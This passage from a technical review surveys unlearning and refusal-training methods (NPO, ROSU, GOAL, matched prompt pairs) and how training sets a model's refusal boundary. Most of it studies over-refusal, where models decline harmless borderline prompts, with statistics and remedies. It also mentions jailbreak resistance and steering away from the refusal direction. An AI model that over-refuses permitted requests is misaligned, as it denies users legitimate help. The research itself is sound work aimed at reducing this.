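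In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this collapse in language models on TOFU, a benchmark built on the biographies of 200 invented authors. Under gradient ascent alone, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, general ability fell to zero, and the model produced gibberish.

Their remedy, NPO, is DPO without the better answer. Its loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

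where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the unwanted answer. This loss cannot fall below 0. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β), a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. Suppose the answer has 100 tokens and the probability of each has dropped to 61% of its original value. With β = 0.1, the weight is then about 0.014.

NPO slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out, since the weight never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained with NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than one trained with gradient ascent. On TOFU, earlier methods struggled to remove even 10% of the authors, while NPO-based methods gave reasonable results at 50%.

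### Forgetting and recovering in turn

Alternation seems well suited to unlearning, because a recovery block can repair what a forgetting block breaks. Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, switched between the two after every epoch when removing one class from an image classifier. Their method, MUDA, uses two forgetting losses instead of gradient ascent. The first moves the internal features of forgotten images into the directions that retained images mostly use. The second trains the model towards its own predictions with the forgotten class removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

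They compared MUDA with ascent alone and with ascent alternating with recovery epochs. To measure what knowledge remained in the model, they trained a new final layer on its frozen features and tested how well the model then recognised each kind of image.

| Training | CIFAR-10: forgotten, retained | Tiny-ImageNet: forgotten, retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.9%, 92.5% | 47.6%, 58.0% |
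| Retrained without the class | 65.4%, 92.1% | 24.0%, 58.0% |
| Ascent alone | 66.8%, 90.2% | 29.6%, 55.1% |
| Ascent alternating with recovery | 75.8%, 91.6% | 37.2%, 56.0% |
| MUDA | 66.4%, 92.3% | 26.0%, 57.4% |

With ascent, the recovery epochs coincided with a gain of about one point on retained images, but also a gain of eight or nine points on the forgotten class. Recovery probably restores features that both kinds of image need. MUDA used the same alternation and came close to the retrained model on both measures, which suggests that the difference comes from the forgetting loss rather than the schedule. Seo and colleagues chose alternation because they expected the losses to interfere if trained together. In their ablation, they removed individual losses but never trained on the plain sum, so the benefit of alternating remains untested.

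Shortening the blocks doesn't make ascent work either. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) alternated single steps of ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. They worked with image generators, the smallest of which generated handwritten digits and had to stop generating the digit 1. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, and the time until fewer than 2% of the generated digits were ones.

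| Update | FID | Time to forget |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 612.3 | 0.024 s |
| Ascent and descent in turn | 266.9 | 0.025 s |
| Gradient surgery | 23.0 | 1.016 s |
| UNO | 21.8 | 0.055 s |
| UNO-S | 21.8 | 0.041 s |

Alternating with descent more than halved the FID but still left the images unrecognisable. On a face generator, it produced blank white images. Ascent reached the forgetting target after about five steps of a 530-step run, so some of the damage may come from continuing past that point.

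The three methods that preserved the images have no ascent step. Surgery here removes the part of the retain-loss gradient that lies along the forget-set gradient, then descends along what remains, so the model trains on what it should keep without relearning what it should forget. UNO minimises the retain loss plus a small multiple of the squared cosine between the two gradients, which pushes them towards right angles. UNO-S alternates UNO steps with surgery steps.

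Alternation might explain the gain of only one method here, UNO-S, and even that gain seems to come from faster steps instead. On digits and faces, UNO and UNO-S both needed about three steps to forget, but UNO-S finished sooner because half of its steps were surgery steps, which take less time than UNO's second-derivative calculations. On a much larger generator, trained to draw labradors when asked for golden retrievers, UNO-S was no faster than UNO.

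### Rewarding agreement between the gradients

The closest thing to a test of the schedule alone comes from Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, again with image models. Let L_S be the loss that ascent minimises and L_C the loss on the retain set. Instead of minimising L_C + L_S, they take a trial step of size α on the retain loss, evaluate the forgetting loss there, and minimise

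L_C(θ) + L_S(θ − α∇L_C(θ)) ≈ L_C + L_S − α ∇L_C·∇L_S.

The last term rewards parameters where the two gradients agree, so training can move toward regions with less conflict rather than removing the conflict from each update. The original toy problem has no such region between the two optima, and with α = 0.1, θ settles at −0.006, almost exactly where the plain sum leaves it. Like NSPO, the method depends on a model having spare parameters.

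The table compares the plain sum with the nested version. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The average covers accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images, as well as the results of an attack that guesses which images were in the training data.

| Data to forget | Plain sum | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 3.15 | 0.89 |
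| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 3.51 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 15.64 | 8.07 |
| Celebrity faces, 10% of people | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Celebrity faces, 50% of people | 18.70 | 0.95 |

The nested version came closer to the retrained model every time, but the plain sum seems to have had the wrong weights. When forgetting half of CIFAR-100, the plain sum forgot too little, misclassifying 16% of the forgotten images, compared with 33% for the retrained model. When forgetting half of the celebrities, it forgot too much, and accuracy on new pictures of the remaining people fell to 45%, compared with 88% after retraining. A larger weight on forgetting might have fixed the CIFAR-100 result, and a smaller one the celebrity result. The experiment didn't sweep the weights, so it doesn't show whether nesting would also beat the best plain sum.

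The method also reduced image quality on harmless prompts in a task closer to content safety. Patel and Qiu removed nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A detector found almost none afterwards, but the FID on harmless prompts worsened from 16.7 to 26.5.

### Retain-neutral steps

Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, tested their method, ROSU, on both image and language models. Forgetting moves up the forget-set gradient, so the objectives conflict when the ordinary gradients on the two sets point the same way. Each update has three steps:

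1. Remove from the forget-set gradient its component along the retain-set gradient. A small move along the remaining direction raises the forget loss without changing the retain loss to first order.
2. Move a short distance in that direction and compute the retain gradient there.
3. Return to the starting point, take a forgetting step in the same direction, and descend along the retain gradient from step 2, with a small correction.

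If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a step still forgets 60% as fast as an unrestricted ascent step of the same length. An older method, UAM, follows the full forget-set gradient in step 2, so it first damages the retained knowledge and then has to repair it.

On images, ROSU and UAM differed most when the forget set was a random tenth of the data, where the gradients overlapped most. ROSU's total accuracy gap to a retrained model was 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.74 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 2.43 and 16.35 for UAM.

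The ranking on language models depends on the purpose. The table gives results for forgetting TOFU authors with Llama-3.2-1B, on scales from 0 to 1. "Resemblance" measures how closely the model matches one never trained on those authors when an attacker tries to detect the deleted data. GradDiff is a weighted sum of gradient ascent and a retain loss.

| Method | Forgetting | Resemblance | Usefulness |
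|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the authors | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| ROSU | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

ROSU has the best overall score of the unlearning methods, but that score combines forgetting, usefulness and resemblance, and NPO beats ROSU on the first two. Someone deleting personal data has reason to care about resemblance, since a conspicuous gap reveals that something was there, but it matters much less to a developer removing hazardous knowledge.

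WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is therefore more relevant to safety. ROSU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 28.9% on biology questions and from 44.0% to 24.6% on cybersecurity questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%. UAM had similar results, with 29.3% on biology, 23.3% on cybersecurity and 56.4% on MMLU, so the restriction added little here.

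Cai and colleagues also removed each part of the update in turn. With only the forgetting step, usefulness on TOFU fell to zero, even though every step was neutral to first order. With only the retain step, the model forgot nothing. These ablations show that ROSU needs both parts, but they don't compare ways of scheduling them.

### Training refusal and unlearning together

DPO on refusals already does something like unlearning, since it lowers the probability of the harmful answer while raising that of the refusal. The same weight scales both effects, and it shrinks as the gap between the answers grows. If the harmful answer has become less likely by the same factor as in the NPO example and β is again 0.1, the push towards refusing falls to about 1% of its initial strength, even if the refusal is no more likely than before.

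In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), Zhao and colleagues use separate losses to teach refusal and to unlearn harmful answers. The first is SFT on refusals, including some that begin after the opening words of a harmful answer, so the model learns to stop partway. The second is NPO on the harmful answer. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. They report that their approach resists several kinds of jailbreak better than DPO does, including attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer.

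In the NSPO experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with W-DOOR gave about a third as many harmful answers on SORRY-Bench as the one trained with half-and-half DPO, but it lost far more accuracy on school mathematics. The experiments did not measure over-refusal. Neither of the two losses penalises refusing a harmless prompt, so over-refusal depends on the harmless examples the developer includes in training.

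### What carries over to refusal

Long suppression blocks can make a model collapse under gradient ascent, but this danger mostly does not carry over to refusal training. The loss in SFT on refusals has a floor, so a long block has little further effect on the training prompts once the model refuses them. Refusal can still keep spreading to other prompts, as it did when Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone. A refusal schedule therefore still has to limit the suppression blocks to protect borderline prompts.

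The choice of loss probably also matters more than the schedule when training refusal. In the BFPO experiments, replacing DPO with IPO made far more answers harmless on the same data and schedule.

Judging unlearning by a model's outputs can also be misleading. Seo and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, and its accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 92.9% to 0%. A new last layer on the same features restored it to 92.9%. Refusal training similarly changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves that knowledge available to an attacker or later fine-tuning.

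Unlearning does not reliably remove knowledge. Mandal and Gottwald retrained their unlearned models on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps. The digit generators learned the forgotten digit more slowly than a model that had never seen it, but the face generators learned 33% to 53% more than a model that had never seen such faces. These were single runs on small image models.

Refusal training is partly meant to keep the model's knowledge. A model that refuses to help with a poisoning can still tell a doctor which dose is toxic. A model that has lost that fact can't help the poisoner or the doctor, and if it gives the doctor a confident wrong answer, B does not change.

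## How training places the refusal boundary

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so the model's usefulness depends on which prompts it refuses. Training can make a model refuse more borderline prompts even when every borderline prompt in the training set is labeled correctly. In an experiment reported in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-7B on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, and on 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers. Half of the borderline prompts came from the hard subset of OR-Bench. The model then answered 58% of held-out prompts from that subset, down from 62%.

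Correct labels specify whether a model should refuse or answer each training prompt, but they don't control how far either behavior generalizes to other prompts. Refusals seem to generalize more easily than helpful answers.

### Why refusals add up

The researchers computed a separate gradient for each training example on Llama-2-7B. The gradients for refusing harmful prompts were similar, and ten directions in parameter space accounted for 78% of their total squared length. The researchers call these directions the *refusal subspace*. For helpful answers to harmless prompts, the best ten directions accounted for only 29%.

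Refusals also use similar wording, which could explain the difference by itself. To check, the researchers paired the harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals. The figure was then 57%, so similar wording explains only part of the concentration.

Gradients from refusals are more alike than gradients from helpful answers to borderline prompts, so training steps that teach refusal reinforce one another more. Learning to answer one borderline prompt helps the model less in answering the next.

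### The pull on a borderline prompt

For a borderline prompt x, let y be a helpful answer and y′ a refusal. The *refusal margin* is

m = log p(y′ | x) − log p(y | x),

which is positive when the model finds the refusal more likely. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the SFT loss for y and y′, and let h be the average gradient for refusing harmful prompts. A small training step on the harmful prompts changes the margin by about

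η (g′ − g)·h.

The margin rises whenever h is more closely aligned with g′ than with g. The step makes a refusal of x more likely even though the training data never pair x with a refusal.

Suppose all three gradients have length 1, with h·g′ = 0.6, h·g = 0.2 and g·g′ = 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.1, each harmful example raises m by 0.04, while training on the helpful answer to x lowers it by 0.07. With two harmful examples for every borderline one, as in the Gemma experiment, m rises by 0.08 and falls by 0.07, a net increase of 0.01. The model therefore drifts towards refusing x even though x is in the training set with the right label. Training on x would lower m even less for a borderline prompt outside the training set.

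To test for this pull, the researchers split (g′ − g)·h into a part A from inside the refusal subspace and a part R from outside it. If A is larger than the absolute value of R, a small enough step must raise the margin. A met this condition for 70% to 84% of held-out borderline prompts, depending on the model and the epoch, and the share did not decline during training. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the pull may affect more prompts.

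The refusal subspace does not contain the whole pull, however. A was typically only 1.16 to 1.25 times as large as R, although the researchers expect R to be small because the subspace holds 82% to 89% of the squared length of h. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was also modest, at 0.24 to 0.37.

The helpful labels can outweigh this pull. On Llama-2-7B, ordinary SFT with the same data lowered the average margin on borderline prompts from 0.215 to −0.093.

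### Projection and contrastive loss

The paper's remedy, GOAL, makes two changes to SFT. The first is a projection that replaces each gradient g from a borderline prompt with g − VVᵀg, where the columns of V are the ten refusal directions. GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful and ordinary prompts unchanged.

This choice is surprising because the harmful gradients cause the pull, yet GOAL leaves them unchanged and removes part of the gradient for the helpful answer. Suppose the first coordinate is the refusal subspace, g = (0.2, 1) and g′ = (1, 0.3). A full step on the helpful answer raises its log probability by 1.04η and the refusal's by 0.5η, so the margin falls by 0.54η. Removing the first coordinate from the step changes these rises to η and 0.3η, so the margin falls by 0.7η, because the refusal's rise shrinks much more than the helpful answer's.

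The projection helps in this way only if, within the subspace, g has a larger inner product with g′ than with itself. This was true for 70% to 76% of held-out borderline prompts. Adam's rescaling could undo a projection, but here only about 4% of the rescaled update's length lay in the refusal subspace.

The second change is a contrastive loss like the one in DCR, but GOAL applies it during refusal training instead of beforehand. The loss pushes the cosine similarity between final-layer activations toward at least 0.75 for two prompts of the same kind, and at most 0.25 for a harmful prompt and a borderline one.

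The researchers added this loss because Llama-2-7B seems to lose information about harm as a prompt passes through its layers. A simple classifier reading the layer 13 activations scored a random harmful prompt above a random borderline one 86% of the time. At layer 29 the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the harm-score example, where scores are normally distributed, these figures correspond to separations of about 1.5 and 0.65.

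Both changes helped on all three models and worked best together. The table shows the share of held-out hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered.

| Training | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 20% |
| Plain SFT | 58% | 66% | 59% |
| Contrastive loss only | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Projection only | 66% | 72% | 70% |
| Both (GOAL) | 70% | 77% | 73% |

Llama-2-7B responded safely to 97.9% of 516 harmful prompts after plain SFT and 98.6% after GOAL. On 200 borderline prompts, human readers counted 21.5% refusals after SFT and 10% after GOAL, and they rated 66.5% and 76% of the answers, respectively, as both helpful and correct. GOAL therefore made the model better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones, rather than more willing to answer both. Newer models may have less to gain, since Qwen3-8B answered 86.0% of the hard prompts after SFT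 and 86.1% after GOAL.

GOAL also comes closer than the other surgery experiments to comparing surgery with tuned fixed weights. Halving the weight on harmful examples raised the share of hard prompts that Llama-2-7B answered from 66% to 69%, but lowered the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 98% to 88%. The researchers didn't try the more obvious remedy of giving borderline examples more weight.

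In one control experiment, which projected against ten random directions, the share of hard prompts answered fell from 66% to 60%. This drop is hard to explain. Ten directions out of more than a million hold a negligible part of any gradient, so projecting against them should change almost nothing. Different random seeds changed the SFT result by less than a point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If some other difference between the runs caused the drop, it might also account for part of the projection's six-point gain.

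### Harmless prompts built from harmful ones

If refusal spreads by resemblance, the best harmless training prompts should resemble the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such prompts directly from the harmful training data. Their *refusal triggers* are what remains of a harmful prompt after the harmful intent is removed. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents as one about getting the documents legally.

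A version of Llama 3 without built-in refusals refused every trigger after training on refusals alone. When training gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and harmless data a weight of 0.8, the model still refused 71% of the triggers. It refused only 45% of the loosest rewrites, which shared the fewest details with the harmful originals.

Xue and colleagues then used 248 of these harmless prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the capability data. The table compares this set with about 22,000 generic instructions. Koala is a set of ordinary user requests.

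| Capability data | Harmful prompts refused | Hard OR-Bench refused | Koala refused | GSM8K refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 22,000 generic prompts | 98.6% | 99.9% | 57.2% | 95.8% |
| 248 matched prompts | 92.1% | 59.2% | 21.1% | 1.0% |

With generic data, the model refused a larger share of the hard harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. The matched data reduced over-refusal on every set, but over-refusal stayed above the untrained model's level, which contradicts the paper's text.

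The generic baseline looks too weak, though, because a model trained on 22,000 helpful answers should not refuse 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In Zbib and colleagues' Arabic experiments, models trained on mixtures with 30% refusals refused at most 36% of harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues don't give the loss weight for their comparison, so it's hard to tell what went wrong.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it varies how closely the harmless prompts match the harmful ones. When GPT-4o rewrote the matched prompts and could drop one detail from each, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. With freer rewriting, they rose to 60%, about the same as with generic data. Refusals of harmful prompts also rose, from 92% to about 96%, a small gain compared with the increase in over-refusal.

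Matching had a larger downside in reinforcement learning. It cut refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts from 98% to 57%, but refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 92% to 75%.

### Pairs that share a topic

López-Ávila and colleagues used matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on political topics. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Both concern the same agency and policy, so the model can distinguish them only by the kind of help requested.

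Adding about 5,000 harmless halves to the training data cut B on held-out pairs from 33% to 4% (see the first section). A later experiment repeated the comparison on two models with longer training and also tested them on XSTest.

| Model and data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without pairs | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
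| Qwen3-8B, with pairs | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without pairs | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with pairs | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

The pairs sharpened the refusal boundary for political prompts but did not reduce over-refusal on XSTest, which fits the finding that gradients for borderline prompts have little in common. A different set of about 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous wording, such as questions about shooting in competitive games, lowered over-refusal on XSTest. Each kind of borderline data seems to improve the boundary only for similar prompts.

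The answers matter as well as the prompts. In another comparison, the researchers kept almost the same harmless prompts but replaced a different model's answers with ones written by Qwen3-8B itself. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers on other tests rose modestly. The researchers also checked the new answers and discarded refusals, so the improvement may not be due only to which model wrote them.

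The training data can also lack harmful prompts near the boundary. The researchers generated refusals by instructing the model to refuse, but with one attempt per prompt, it failed to refuse 20% of the harmful prompts. Discarding these would probably remove many of the prompts closest to the boundary. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share without a refusal to 0.2%.

Neither study varied the schedule, so neither shows that data near the boundary matter more than the schedule does. The effect sizes are suggestive, though. Adding pairs lowered B by 29 to 53 points. Cutting the share of refusals to 5% in the Arabic experiments lowered B by 6 to 13 points, on different prompts and with some loss of H.

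### How the form of training changes refusal inside the model

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of training on three base models. The first was ordinary SFT on 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second used the same prompts but added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, which combines SFT with training to prefer the better of two answers and needs no reference model.

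The table gives B on XSTest, then the share of StrongREJECT prompts that got a harmful answer. StrongREJECT includes direct and disguised harmful requests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0%, 65.5% | 0.4%, 72.1% | 17.2%, 33.3% |
| SFT | 59.6%, 34.3% | 36.0%, 31.0% | 62.4%, 7.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8%, 6.7% | 0.8%, 7.9% | 24.0%, 4.3% |
| ORPO | 34.4%, 1.2% | 31.6%, 0.0% | 32.0%, 3.8% |

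Adding reasoning improved both measures on every model, with the same prompts and schedule. A short refusal shows the model what to do, and the reasoning also shows it which feature of the request matters. ORPO did well too, but it used a different set of prompts, so the comparison is less direct. Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal by searching for stock phrases, which may miss refusals, especially by the base models.

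The *refusal direction* is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. SFT, ORPO and training with reasoning all turned this direction away from the base model's. The directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one after training with reasoning.

To find which components produce refusals, researchers copied one component's activations from a harmless prompt into the model's run on a harmful one and measured the effect on refusal. In Llama after SFT, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a layer that processes each word position separately, and it promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effects were spread across more components.

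Results from the other models don't support Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that Gemma over-refuses after SFT and ORPO because its refusals depend about equally on many components. After SFT, Llama's refusals depended much more on one component, yet it over-refused more than Gemma did. The layout of these components may help explain which attacks succeed, but so far it explains little about where the boundary lies.

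Changing activations after training can still correct some mistakes. Steering the ORPO-trained Gemma model away from the refusal direction cut its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% with little increase in harmful answers. But in Llama models trained with SFT or ORPO, moderate steering reduced accuracy on a set of MMLU questions to zero.

### Checking what preference data teach about refusal

A developer can also look for the problem before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) analysed preference data using features extracted from a model's activations. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers grouped features that occur together, then compared how often each group appeared in the better and the worse answers.

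A count over the whole dataset could show that the better answers contain more refusals, but not whether those refusals answer unsafe prompts or harmless requests for advice. Bhalla and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison for each kind of prompt to distinguish a useful safety signal from one that teaches over-refusal.

An analysis of Dolci, a widely used open dataset, found examples that reward compliance with unsafe requests. As expected, Llama-3.1-8B became less safe after DPO on this data. Across the dataset, the predicted changes in features accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes. For specific kinds of prompt, the predictions accounted for only 58%, and a developer would need these narrower predictions to find over-refusal.

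They also describe four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait:

- Filtering removes the examples, or the words, that teach the trait.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.
- *Inoculation prompting* asks for the trait in the training prompt, so the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. The developer leaves the request out when the model is in use.
- Activation steering adds the trait to the activations during training, so the parameters don't have to change to produce it.

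In tests with traits such as excessive cheerfulness, all four methods reduced the trait, though filtering single words was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer. Unlike these traits, which were unwanted everywhere, refusal is unwanted only on harmless prompts. Subtracting a refusal score from every reward would presumably just move the boundary. To sharpen it, the developer would have to subtract the score only on harmless prompts, and would therefore need to know which prompts are harmless.

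### A toy boundary with two parameters

The toy problem has a single parameter for caution, so training can move its boundary but cannot sharpen it. A second parameter makes both possible. Let the log-odds of refusal be

- harmful prompt: −2 + u + ½v
- borderline prompt: −2 + u − ½v

The weight on features that both kinds of prompt share, such as alarming words, is u, and the weight on features that distinguish them is v. Both weights start at 0, so the model initially refuses 12% of each kind. Raising u moves the boundary towards more refusal, and raising v sharpens it.

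A gradient step towards refusing the harmful prompt raises u by 1 and v by 0.5. This raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.25 on the harmful prompt and by 0.75 on the borderline one, so the step also pulls the borderline prompt towards refusal. A step towards answering the borderline prompt lowers u by 1 and raises v by 0.5. After one step of each, the changes to u, which affects both prompts equally, have cancelled, and v, which moves them in opposite directions, has risen by 1.

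This leads to a prediction for each schedule. "Measured" means an experiment has shown the effect on both sides of the boundary, and "inferred" means the prediction rests on the mechanism alone.

| Schedule | Predicted effect on the boundary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weights mostly move it | Measured |
| Short alternating blocks | Same as a weighted sum | Inferred |
| Long alternating blocks | Position depends on the last block | Inferred |
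| Separate stages | Position depends on the last stage | Inferred |
| Gradual change of weights | Position depends mainly on the final weights | Inferred |
| Contrastive stage before refusal training | Sharpened | Measured |
| Lagrange multiplier on harm | Moved until the model meets the limit | Inferred |
| Constraint switching on harm | Moved to the limit, with small swings | Inferred |
| Surgery triggered by conflict | Sharpened faster, if conflicts occur | Inferred |
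| GOAL's projection | Sharpened | Measured |

The Arabic experiments support the first prediction, since changing the share of refusals changed B and H but had little effect on their separation. Halving the weight in the GOAL experiments also moved B and H in the same direction, but reduced safety much more.

With long blocks, the last block matters less as training goes on. Suppose training alternates between five refusal steps and five steps on borderline prompts, all of equal strength. B is 85% after the first refusal block, 32% after the second and 4% after the third. The swing in u is the same each time, but v keeps growing, so the borderline prompts end up too far from the threshold for the swing to matter. A developer could test this by measuring B at the end of every block, which none of the alternation experiments did.

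When training is split into stages, borderline prompts should help more after refusal training than before it. A model that has not yet learned to refuse already answers most of them, so the SFT gradient is small. After refusal training, the model wrongly refuses some of them, and a borderline stage can correct those mistakes, though it will also lower H somewhat. A contrastive stage can still work early because it trains activations to differ, whether or not the model already gives the right answers.

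A multiplier or a switch determines when training stops pushing towards refusal, which should prevent some of the over-refusal that would result from continuing long after the model meets the limit. But every suppression step still raises u along with v, so a limit on harm alone gives no particular help in sharpening the boundary. A second limit, on over-refusal, can sharpen it more because it brings borderline prompts into training.

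Surgery has a clear advantage in the example. A plain step on the borderline prompt lowers that prompt's log-odds of refusal by 1.25 but also lowers the harmful prompt's by 0.75. With surgery that protects suppression, the step lowers the borderline prompt's log-odds by 0.8 and leaves the harmful prompt's unchanged. After one step of each kind, symmetric surgery raises v by 1.6, compared with 1 for the plain sum, and leaves u unchanged, so the plain sum would reach the same point with more steps.

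Real gradients may not conflict in this way. A helpful answer teaches style and content as well as the decision to answer, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* argues that the pull does not have to appear as a negative inner product. PCGrad would then have little to remove. In that paper, Llama-2-7B answered 67% of the hard prompts with PCGrad and 66% after plain SFT.

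### When no schedule can help

If the capability data contain only ordinary prompts, with none of the features behind u and v, training on them changes neither parameter. Only refusal steps then change u and v, and each one raises u by twice as much as v. The borderline prompt's log-odds of refusal therefore rise 60% as much as the harmful prompt's, whatever the weights, order or block lengths.

A model that refuses 50% of harmful prompts also refuses 31% of borderline ones, and the borderline rate rises to 63% when the model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 72% when it refuses 95%. A multiplier that weights the two objectives, or a switch that alternates between them, can only choose a point on this curve. Gradient surgery that acts only when the objectives' gradients conflict has no effect, because the gradients are at right angles. By contrast, a model trained with one borderline example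 for every refusal example can refuse 95% of harmful prompts and only about 0.1% of borderline ones.

Real data are rarely as bad as this example. If ordinary prompts share some of the features behind u, training on them brings u back down and leaves the gain in v. This may be why general Arabic instructions sharpened Fanar's boundary even though Zbib and colleagues had not chosen them to be borderline. Real borderline prompts are more varied than the one in the example, so a few hundred on one topic will not protect other topics.

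A developer can check for this by plotting B against H for several schedules trained on the same data. If all the points lie on one curve and no point on that curve gives an acceptable trade-off, the remedy is to change the data, either by adding borderline prompts from the topics where the model over-refuses or by adding reasoning to the answers.
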